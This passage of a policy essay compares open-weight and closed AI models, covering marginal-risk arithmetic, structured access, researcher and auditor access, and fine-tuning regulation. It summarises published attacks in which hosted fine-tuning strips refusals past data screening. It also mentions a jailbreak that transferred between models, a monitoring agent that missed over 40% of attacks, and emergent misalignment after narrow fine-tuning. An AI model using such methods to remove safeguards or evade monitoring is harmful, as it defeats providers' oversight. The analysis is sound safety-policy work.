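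The 2025 tests weaken that argument, since Murphy's team got at least one attack past whatever screening each provider used. NTIA makes a better point elsewhere in the report, that a developer who publishes weights can no longer monitor their use or withdraw access. An attack that gets past data screening does not by itself defeat monitoring.

NTIA concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open-weight models, partly by tracking how long they take to match the abilities of closed ones. It acknowledged that this approach might produce evidence for withholding a model's weights only after their release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

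The comparison between open and closed models mattered less in 2024, when NTIA wrote that no current model of either kind gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than public information did. If a model offers no useful help, it hardly matters how easily someone can remove its safeguards. NTIA's judgement is now harder to defend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons.

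The three conditions also apply to benefits, where hosted fine-tuning again narrows the difference between open and closed models. A company that wants a model adapted to its own documents can often buy one from a closed provider, so only part of this benefit of open weights is marginal. Keeping sensitive data on one's own machines and studying a model's internal workings remain marginal benefits because hosted services offer neither.

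### Opposite conclusions from the same results

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses the 2023 attacks to argue against restricting open weights. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The main reason for restricting open-weight models is that fine-tuning can remove their safeguards.
2. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of any closed model that customers are allowed to fine-tune.
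3. Therefore, restricting open weights leaves the underlying vulnerability in place.

This conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish that open release adds little risk. A measure can leave a vulnerability in place and still prevent most of the resulting harm, so one would also have to show that stripped closed models are about as dangerous as stripped open ones. Gomes doesn't claim that. He accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, and argues more narrowly that the gain may disappear if restrictions push people towards unsupervised places.

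His evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted AI chips, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. People clearly evade restrictions, but neither example concerns someone looking for a model without safeguards. If restrictions on open weights pushed such a person to a hosted service that keeps logs, they would be easier to monitor. The argument is stronger for people who would turn to a badly run service abroad or to open-weight models that are already public.

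Gomes also identifies a gap in European rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant, and fine-tuning that removes refusals uses too little computing power to qualify. This is a good reason to judge modifications by their effects rather than by the computing power they use. But open and closed models still differ, because the provider of a hosted model controls the modified version and a regulator can tell that provider what to check.

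Henderson and colleagues see the same attacks as a reason for more caution about closed models. They note that OpenAI had argued its language models were not high-risk so long as it prohibited high-risk uses, assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable precautions. This argument depends on the safeguards holding, but a service that lets customers change the model undermines them. Because such services "can bridge the risk difference" between closed and open models, Henderson and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on how people use models, on sharing information and on reducing risks, and less on whether the weights are public.

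Murphy and colleagues go further and recommend that companies and policymakers treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", the same model with its safeguards removed. The recommendation applies to both closed and open-weight models until someone develops safeguards that fine-tuning can't remove. Taken literally, it means that a provider should open a closed model to fine-tuning only if it would accept a version without safeguards in circulation.

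Both arguments start from the claim that closed and open-weight models are equally dangerous once their safeguards are removed. If that is true, regulators should treat them alike for consistency, but whether to be lenient or strict with both depends on how much harm such models can do, which the attack experiments didn't measure. The claim of equal danger is also doubtful, and if it is false, both conclusions are much weaker.

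Peter Henderson is first author of the Stanford brief and a co-author of the six-step framework. The brief and the framework are compatible, since a closed model may have weak defences and still be less dangerous than an open one.

### Why open weights may still add more risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes models that customers can fine-tune through a service, such as GPT-5, as closed, and says that safeguards are much easier to remove when the weights are public. Kapoor and Bommasani both belonged to its writing group, so its writers had not overlooked the attacks on closed models.

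Casper and colleagues similarly hold that open-weight models give attackers more ways in, and that researchers know less about how to defend them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that once the weights are public, the removal of safeguards can't be undone. This is a firmer difference between open and closed models than cost, which can be low for both when the attacker knows the method.

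Tse and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accept that fine-tuning services can override the refusals of hosted models. They still recommend a lower threshold for treating a capability as dangerous in open-weight models. One reason is that ordinary users can download a version from which a skilled team has already removed the refusals. Z.AI publishes open-weight models itself, so it was arguing for a stricter standard than its commercial interest would suggest.

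However, their approach has a gap. They would assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, but a closed model as its provider intends it to run, with refusals and monitoring in place. That is reasonable for a closed model that nobody outside the provider can train. If customers can fine-tune the model, an assessor can no longer count on its refusals, but may still be able to count on the monitoring. The "evil twin" claim is most useful in this case. A provider that sells fine-tuning should measure the dangerous capabilities of a version of the model with its refusals removed, and separately assess how well it can monitor and stop the people who use such a version.

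### An illustrative comparison

Invented numbers can show how these disagreements relate to each other. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse a model for a project that takes 100 queries. An attacker succeeds only by obtaining a model that complies, staying unnoticed until the project is finished, and gaining useful help beyond what a web search would have given. If these have probabilities $p$, $u$ and $h$, with each depending only on the kind of access, the expected number of successes is

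$$S = 100 \times p \times u \times h.$$

With open weights, nearly everyone can download a version with its safeguards already removed, so let $p = 0.9$. No provider monitors use, so $u = 1$. With hosted fine-tuning, screening and tests stop some attackers, so let $p = 0.6$. If the provider has a 1% chance of noticing each query, the chance of finishing unnoticed is $u \approx 0.37$. Without fine-tuning, attackers must rely on jailbreaks, so let $p = 0.2$. Assume the models are equally capable, with $h = 0.5$ in all three cases.

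| Access | Gets a compliant model | Stays unnoticed | Gains useful help | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Closed, fine-tuning offered, use monitored | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.5 | About 11 |
| Closed, fine-tuning offered, fine-tuned use unmonitored | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Closed, no fine-tuning, use monitored | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.5 | About 4 |

The marginal risk of open release is 45 minus the risk of the closed arrangement used as the baseline. It is about 41 if the closed model can't be fine-tuned, about 34 if it can be and the provider monitors use at this level, and 15 if the provider offers fine-tuning without monitoring the results. The argument that open release adds less risk than people suppose is therefore right about the direction, but hosted fine-tuning with this level of monitoring lowers the marginal risk by only about 7.

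These results can also be used to test the claim that offering fine-tuning amounts to releasing the weights. Compared with a closed model that outsiders cannot fine-tune, a monitored service adds about 7 successes, less than a fifth of the roughly 41 that an open release adds. An unmonitored service adds about 26, nearly two-thirds of the effect of open release. The term "evil twin" therefore exaggerates the effect of a monitored service, though it is fair for an unmonitored one.

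The calculation assumes the same 100 attackers in every case, although open weights are available to more people, including some who would never risk opening an account. It also counts every success as equally harmful, although even late detection can limit the damage on a hosted service.

### Equal freedom and equal capability

The argument for parity assumes that an attacker can use a stripped model equally freely however they obtained it. In the example, freedom of use affects marginal risk more than ease of stripping does. If removing a hosted model's safeguards became as easy as obtaining a stripped open-weight model, with $p = 0.9$ for both, the marginal risk of open release would fall only from 34 to 28. If instead the hosted model could be used as freely as the open one, the marginal risk would fall to 15. The published attacks mainly concern $p$ and provide much less evidence about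 what would happen to a customer who then spent weeks using the model for a harmful project.

Freedom also depends on the length of the project. An attacker who needs a single answer has a 99% chance of getting it unnoticed, so the monitored service would allow about 30 successes and open release would add only 15. If the project takes 500 queries, hardly any attackers would finish unnoticed, and open release would add nearly all of its 45 successes. The risk added by open release therefore varies with the type of misuse, which is a good reason to follow Kapoor and colleagues in analysing one threat at a time.

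Parity also requires the models to be equally capable. That is roughly true of Google's best fine-tunable model and the best open-weight ones, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is much older. If an outdated model gave useful help to only 20% of the attackers who got that far, the monitored service would allow about 4 successes. Open release of a better model would then add about 41, the same as if the provider offered no fine-tuning. The ability to remove safeguards from a weak closed model therefore does not justify releasing a strong open-weight one.

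The difference could be reversed if a provider opened its best model to fine-tuning. Even if that model helped every attacker who removed its safeguards and stayed unnoticed, the monitored service would allow only 22 successes, half as many as open weights. Without monitoring, it would allow 60, making it more dangerous than open weights. Good monitoring matters most when a provider's fine-tunable model is much more capable than any downloadable model.

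Few studies test all of these conditions together. OpenAI compared gpt-oss, with its safeguards removed, to closed models, but only on capability. Tse and colleagues say that most assessments of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. NTIA said in 2024 that the difference in risk between jailbreaking a closed model and modifying an open one was unclear.

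### A poor baseline makes a release look safe

In the example, an open release leads to 45 successes whichever baseline the analyst chooses. The baseline affects only how many of them the analyst attributes to the release. If the closed provider stops monitoring fine-tuned models, the measured risk of open release drops from 34 to 15 because the closed service has become less safe, even though the open-weight model is exactly as dangerous as before.

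The reverse happens when closed providers improve their safeguards. If they introduced monitoring, successes through the closed service would fall from 30 to 11, and the marginal risk of open release would rise from 15 to 34. People would be safer, at least until the open release, even though the number used to judge that release had more than doubled. Marginal risk measures only the difference between two options, so when both are dangerous, a small value isn't evidence in favour of either.

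NTIA used marginal risk to avoid stricter rules for open-weight models than for similarly risky alternatives, but added that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The argument from closed models therefore also has to assume that the closed baseline is acceptable. For anyone who thinks unmonitored fine-tuning of a capable model is too dangerous, the small increase of 15 successes from open release is mainly a reason to fix the closed service.

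A baseline can also change after the weights are released. A developer who justified an open release by comparing it with OpenAI's fine-tuning service would lose that justification when the service closes, but couldn't withdraw the model. In the example, the marginal risk would rise from 34 to 41 with no change to the open-weight model. It would be safer to judge an irreversible release against both the closed arrangement in place at the time and the best one that providers could realistically adopt.

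Releasing an open-weight model can also make the closed models it is compared against less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers can study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and NTIA mentions a jailbreak discovered on Meta's Llama 2 that worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A comparison that treats the two kinds of model as separate misses this part of the added risk, and also the benefit if researchers use the open model to find a weakness first and providers fix it.

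### How small increases add up

NTIA's third condition compares a new open-weight model with those already public. This makes sense for judging what one more release would change. If an equally capable model is already available for download, attackers gain nothing from the new one, so its marginal risk is close to zero. Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if its capabilities are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

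Every release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that each new open-weight model raises the chance of useful help by five percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.6, and so on. Each adds $100 \times 0.9 \times 1 \times 0.05 = 4.5$ expected successes, so a rule that permitted any release adding fewer than five would allow them all. After ten releases, the total would double from 45 to 90, although no single developer had added much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases that look acceptable individually can compound into a substantial one.

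Closed fine-tuning services can contribute to the same process. A provider can defend an unmonitored service by pointing to existing open-weight models, while an open-weight developer can defend a release by pointing to existing services. Starting from a closed model without fine-tuning, the unmonitored service would add about 26 successes and a later open release would add 15. If the open release came first, it would add 41 and the service would add almost none, for the same total of 45. Each developer has an incentive to let another go first and then describe its own contribution as marginal.

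Better defences could slow or even reverse this growth. Tse and colleagues make society's ability to withstand harm one of the four factors in their thresholds, and point out that open-weight models can strengthen it by giving defenders tools to adapt. But defenders have to adapt faster than attackers gain from the same models. Nobody can assume that they will, and a comparison with last month's releases wouldn't show whether they had.

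Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also suggest lighter checks for open-weight models well below the closed frontier. Under that rule alone, an open-weight model of a given ability would come to qualify for lighter checks as closed models improved, even though it could do as much harm as before. Their framework limits this with red lines, which are fixed levels of danger at which a developer should suspend a release regardless of how the model compares with others. A regulator could apply the same idea to fine-tuning services by setting a level of dangerous capability above which no provider may sell fine-tuning unless it can show that it monitors the results.

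## The use of these results in structured-access arguments

Structured access is the policy of keeping a model's weights private while letting people use the model through a service that the developer controls. It depends on controlling both how people use the model and whether they can change it. A provider that sells fine-tuning gives up some of its control over changes.

### Controlling use and controlling modification

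In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. People can use the model, but they don't get the information needed to build a modified version. Laboratories that make DNA to order work similarly, since they can screen each order and refuse a dangerous one.

He divides the developer's controls into two groups. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the software, such as refusal training, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers or blocking those who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls.

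Shevlane considered a cloud service much better than a download for preventing modification, because its users have no copy to modify. He also doubted that developers could make a download safe by leaving something out. Microsoft researchers had released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code needed to generate text, because its answers were often offensive. People could use the chatbot only if they found substitute code online, and those who did had full access to it.

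When OpenAI was planning to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3, Shevlane suggested that developers could let cloud customers modify models "at arm's length" and vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. His version of structured access therefore included hosted fine-tuning, provided the vetting worked. In the 2025 attacks, Murphy's team showed that it often didn't by removing refusals on services that screened training data as well as on one that did not.

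A provider that permits fine-tuning can no longer reliably control how customers modify the model, but it can still control how they use it. A customer who trains away the model's refusals removes one control on use, which was stored in the weights. The provider still has its filters, its account rules and the power to revoke access.

Once a customer has trained a model's refusals away, the remaining controls matter more. Suppose that refusals fail to stop 10% of harmful requests, that an external filter misses 20%, and that the two fail independently. Together they let through $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$. Without the refusals, the filter alone lets through 20%, ten times as many. A provider that sells fine-tuning should therefore judge a model's safety by the controls that customers can't change, and should make sure that those controls run on fine-tuned models.

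### Hosted fine-tuning on the gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access. A fully closed system stays inside the developer's organisation. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, as OpenAI did with four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. Hosted access lets people use the model through a simple interface such as a chat window. API access lets customers' software query the model and sometimes fine-tune it. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one also comes with its training data and other components.

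The table places the main kinds of access on this scale. In low-level hosted training, customers choose the loss function and direct individual training steps, while the provider keeps the weights.

| Kind of access | Level on Solaiman's gradient | Can the user change the model? | Can the provider control use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting in a chat window | Hosted | No | Yes |
| Prompting through an API | API | No | Yes |
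| Hosted fine-tuning | API | Yes, within the provider's settings and checks | Yes |
| Low-level hosted training | None of its own; closest to API | Yes, almost freely | Yes |
| Download | Downloadable | Yes, freely | No |

Solaiman puts prompting and fine-tuning through an API at the same level of access, although only fine-tuning lets a customer remove refusals. Solaiman also wrote that API access was unlikely to create a "modified version" of a model. The first fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were published later that year, and they make that claim hard to defend for any API that includes fine-tuning.

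Two scales would describe access better than one: how freely people can change the model, and how well the provider can monitor their use of it. Low-level hosted training is close to a download on the first scale and close to ordinary API access on the second. A single scale would still mislead even if it had a level for fine-tuning between API access and download. A regulator who allowed "API access" to a dangerous model without considering both scales could permit much more than intended.

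Solaiman separates the technical form of access from the choice of who gets it. A developer can open any of these forms to the public or restrict it to selected people, which she calls gating. Gating a download is unreliable because people can pass the weights on. Gating an API works better, though users can still share their login details. Microsoft has offered GPT-5 fine-tuning to approved customers only, which is an example of gated API access.

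### Why researchers and auditors want more than prompting

A developer could stop offering fine-tuning if it weakens control over a model. The main argument against doing so comes from external researchers.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access third-party researchers need. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven, all mainly at universities, said that the access available to them largely determined which projects they pursued. One described projects that were impossible without fine-tuning because their purpose was to study how it changed a model's behaviour. Open-weight models were no substitute in that case, since the largest were too costly and complicated to fine-tune.

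The access researchers needed varied by field. Those who measured what models could do often managed with prompting alone, while those who studied models' internal workings wanted nearly every kind of access. Work on alignment, which tries to make models behave as intended, relied heavily on fine-tuning, and none of the alignment papers in the review had used an API. Bucknall and Trager recommend that providers build a "research API" for sufficiently trusted researchers with relevant projects. Providers would offer at least supervised fine-tuning, explain how their training method works, and keep old models available so that others could continue the research.

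In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can find failures by prompting a model but can't rule out others, because nobody can try every prompt. Fine-tuning gives auditors another way to search for abilities that refusals hide. It also reproduces what a customer could do after deployment. Casper and colleagues recommend "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 let outsiders do a limited version of this.

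*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends prompting as the minimum access that every audit needs, because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. They clearly do when a service sells fine-tuning. An auditor who only prompts the standard model learns nothing about the variants that customers can make from it, so auditors should be able to fine-tune the model at least as freely as customers can.

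Giving auditors deeper access is risky because a person who can uncover a dangerous ability can also use it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this risk. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. They could work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could bind them, as they bind financial auditors. None of these arrangements requires the developer to hand over the weights or sell fine-tuning to the public.

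### What restrictions would cost research

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on one narrow task through OpenAI's service made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They also found the effect in open-weight models, though mostly in a weaker form, so researchers with only downloaded models could have discovered it but might have underestimated it. The studies that revealed the fine-tuning attacks depended on hosted services even more directly, because they were about the services themselves.

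OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service already prevents research groups without an active account from repeating any of this work on its models. Attackers lose little, because the best open-weight models are much more capable than GPT-4.1.

Researchers can use those open-weight models too, so they lose less from the closure. In 2023 one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called the best downloadable models "borderline viable" for studying certain behaviours. The best downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by months, so they are much more useful for general questions about fine-tuning than they were then, at least to groups that can afford the hardware.

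Researchers can't use open-weight models to find out whether a particular company's refusals and screening withstand an attack. This limitation matters most when a company sells fine-tuning to selected customers but not to outside researchers, because the risk then continues without independent tests. It matters little if the company has stopped selling fine-tuning altogether.

Several organisations have proposed separate access for researchers to avoid this outcome. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users have. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, matches kinds of access to their security risks and proposes that access should expire. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues for giving outside safety researchers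 the same access as a laboratory's own staff.

Who approves the researchers also matters, because a company has a reason to turn away someone who plans to publish a successful attack on its product. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme alongside the companies' own. An independent body would have less reason to reject applicants for being critical of the company, though it could still reject careless ones.

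### Proposals for a separate fine-tuning tier

These arguments support treating fine-tuning as a separate tier of access, with stricter conditions than prompting. The proposals differ in which part of the gap between closed and open-weight models they would affect: the resources needed to remove safeguards, the freedom to use the model once they are removed, or the capabilities available to an attacker.

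| Proposal | Who supports it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, for more capable models | Freedom of use |
| Vetted customers | Shevlane; Bucknall and Trager and GovAI for researchers | Cost of removal and freedom of use |
| A cap on the capability of tunable models | None of these works directly; the lowest MAIAM tier comes closest | Capability reached |
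| Testing the model as if its refusals were gone | Murphy and colleagues; Casper, Kolt and colleagues as part of an audit | Nothing directly, but it measures capability reached |
| A safety case that assumes total safeguard failure | Murphy and colleagues | Capability reached |

An identity check makes it easier to find out who removed a model's refusals, but it doesn't make them harder to remove. It deters an attacker only if the provider also keeps logs and might notice the misuse. Someone with a stolen account or a plausible-looking company could pass it.

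Vetting customers is more demanding, because applicants have to explain who they are and why they need the service. It also makes the service small enough to supervise closely. If a gated programme runs 500 jobs a year and a reviewer spends two hours on each, the reviews take 1,000 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person. Reviewing 100,000 jobs on a public service with the same care would take about 100 full-time reviewers. Close review still has limits. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so each finished model would need testing too. Vetting also excludes small businesses that can't easily prove their good intentions.

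A capability cap would instead make the stripped model less useful. Providers already have something like one, since they rarely open their best models to fine-tuning, though their reasons may be commercial. A deliberate cap could keep every tunable model no more capable than the best open-weight one. Hosted fine-tuning would then offer attackers no extra capability, unless they lacked the hardware for the largest open-weight models. But the cap would rise with each stronger open-weight release. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would not, but someone would have to decide where to set it and how to measure that capability.

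Deciding whether to sell fine-tuning requires testing the model with its refusals removed. Murphy and colleagues want companies to test capabilities extensively in this way before they release any fine-tunable model. This should take modest effort, because a developer with the weights can produce a helpful-only version more easily than any customer can. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it. The tests don't reduce risk by themselves, but without them a provider can't know how much risk it takes on by selling fine-tuning.

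Murphy and colleagues also make the strictest proposal. They want a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) showing that a fine-tunable model can't cause severe harm "even in the likely event of total safeguard failure". If "total" includes monitoring, filters and bans as well as refusals, keeping the model on the provider's own servers would not count toward the safety case, and the model would have to be about as harmless as one whose weights the developer could safely publish.

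This standard is reasonable for a provider that can't show that its monitoring works, but too strict for one that can. Public evidence that monitoring works is scarce. A fairer standard would assume that refusals fail completely and rely on each remaining control only as far as tests support it. If the helpful-only model could not cause severe harm, the provider could offer fine-tuning to anyone. If it could cause such harm, the provider would have to show that it could detect and stop misuse in time. Otherwise, it would have to restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers or withhold it.

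The proposals work best together because each leaves out something that another supplies. Vetting does little if nobody has tested what the model can do, and the provider has to act on the test results for them to be of much use. Testing should come first because it requires few resources and determines how strict the other measures need to be.

### Tiers set by regulators

Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose a more general scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (September 2026). It would cover all access to AI systems and be run by regulating bodies instead of developers. The first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as models become more capable. In the third, only vetted organisations may use models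 at or near the frontier, and the weights stay private.

Four indicators determine a model's tier: its capability ($C$), how autonomously it acts ($A$), the consequences of failure in its field ($D$), and its intended use and demonstrated safety ($S$). Each indicator points to tier 1, 2 or 3, and the highest one decides:

$$T = \max\{T_C,\, T_A,\, T_D,\, T_S\}.$$

A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could therefore belong in tier 3. Taking the maximum stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous score on one indicator with safe scores on the others.

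Toh and Jain say that the right to modify a model should depend on its tier, but they don't set out rules for fine-tuning services. Their safety indicator would still partly apply to such services, because it includes whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning. A model whose safeguards are known to be removable gets the narrowest access its tier allows or moves up a tier provisionally. Every model in the 2025 tests would fall into this group, as would nearly any model that relies on ordinary refusal training, so the criterion would do little to separate safer models from more dangerous ones until developers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

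Their scheme also depends on hosted attacks being easier to manage than attacks on downloaded weights. Toh and Jain describe an attack through a fine-tuning service as "detectable and revocable by the provider". They are right that it is revocable, but calling it detectable is too confident, because the best version of the auditing agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* missed more than 40% of attacks.

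The scheme would affect every part of the closed-open gap, since it would limit who can get a capable model, keep frontier weights on monitored servers and cap the capability of models that anyone can alter. It would also need national regulators to agree on the tiers and enforce them. Toh and Jain acknowledge that some developers would publish weights anyway and that restricting the best models would concentrate power. Shevlane had answered a similar objection by distinguishing the freedom to use a technology from the power to decide how others use it. Publishing weights gives more people that freedom, but sharing the power requires public rules for whoever controls access. A regulator could provide such rules, but a company's terms of service could not.

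### Fine-tuning access in law and developers' frameworks

European law does not yet treat the sale of fine-tuning as a separate category of risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on modified models, a modification generally counts as significant only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so for one model the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, a third is about 3.3 trillion. Zhan and colleagues attacked GPT-4 with 340 examples. If each had 1,000 tokens and the job made ten passes, it would process 3.4 million tokens, about a millionth of the 3.3 trillion. Even the attempts to teach filtered models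 hazardous biology used only some 300 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of it.

For hosted models, a rule about what providers must check before they sell fine-tuning would be more useful. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to this. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. They also commit to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't specify what that access must include, so a company could reasonably claim that prompting is enough even when an evaluator has reasonably asked to fine-tune the model.

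Developers' frameworks mostly tie safeguards to capability levels. According to Toh and Jain, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what the developer must do as a model becomes more capable, but contain little about who may obtain that capability. Tse and colleagues acknowledge attacks through fine-tuning services in their framework, but they include API hosting among the safer alternatives to publishing a risky model's weights, and they don't distinguish services that allow training from those that don't.

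Z.AI, which helped write that framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights last. A provider could introduce fine-tuning the same way, first to testers and then to approved customers. Unlike Z.AI, the provider could stop or reverse the process at every stage.

Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers repeat the relevant safety tests whenever they change how they release a model. They don't say whether this covers a hosted model that customers could previously only prompt and can now fine-tune. It should, because customers can then remove refusals that the earlier test results depended on.
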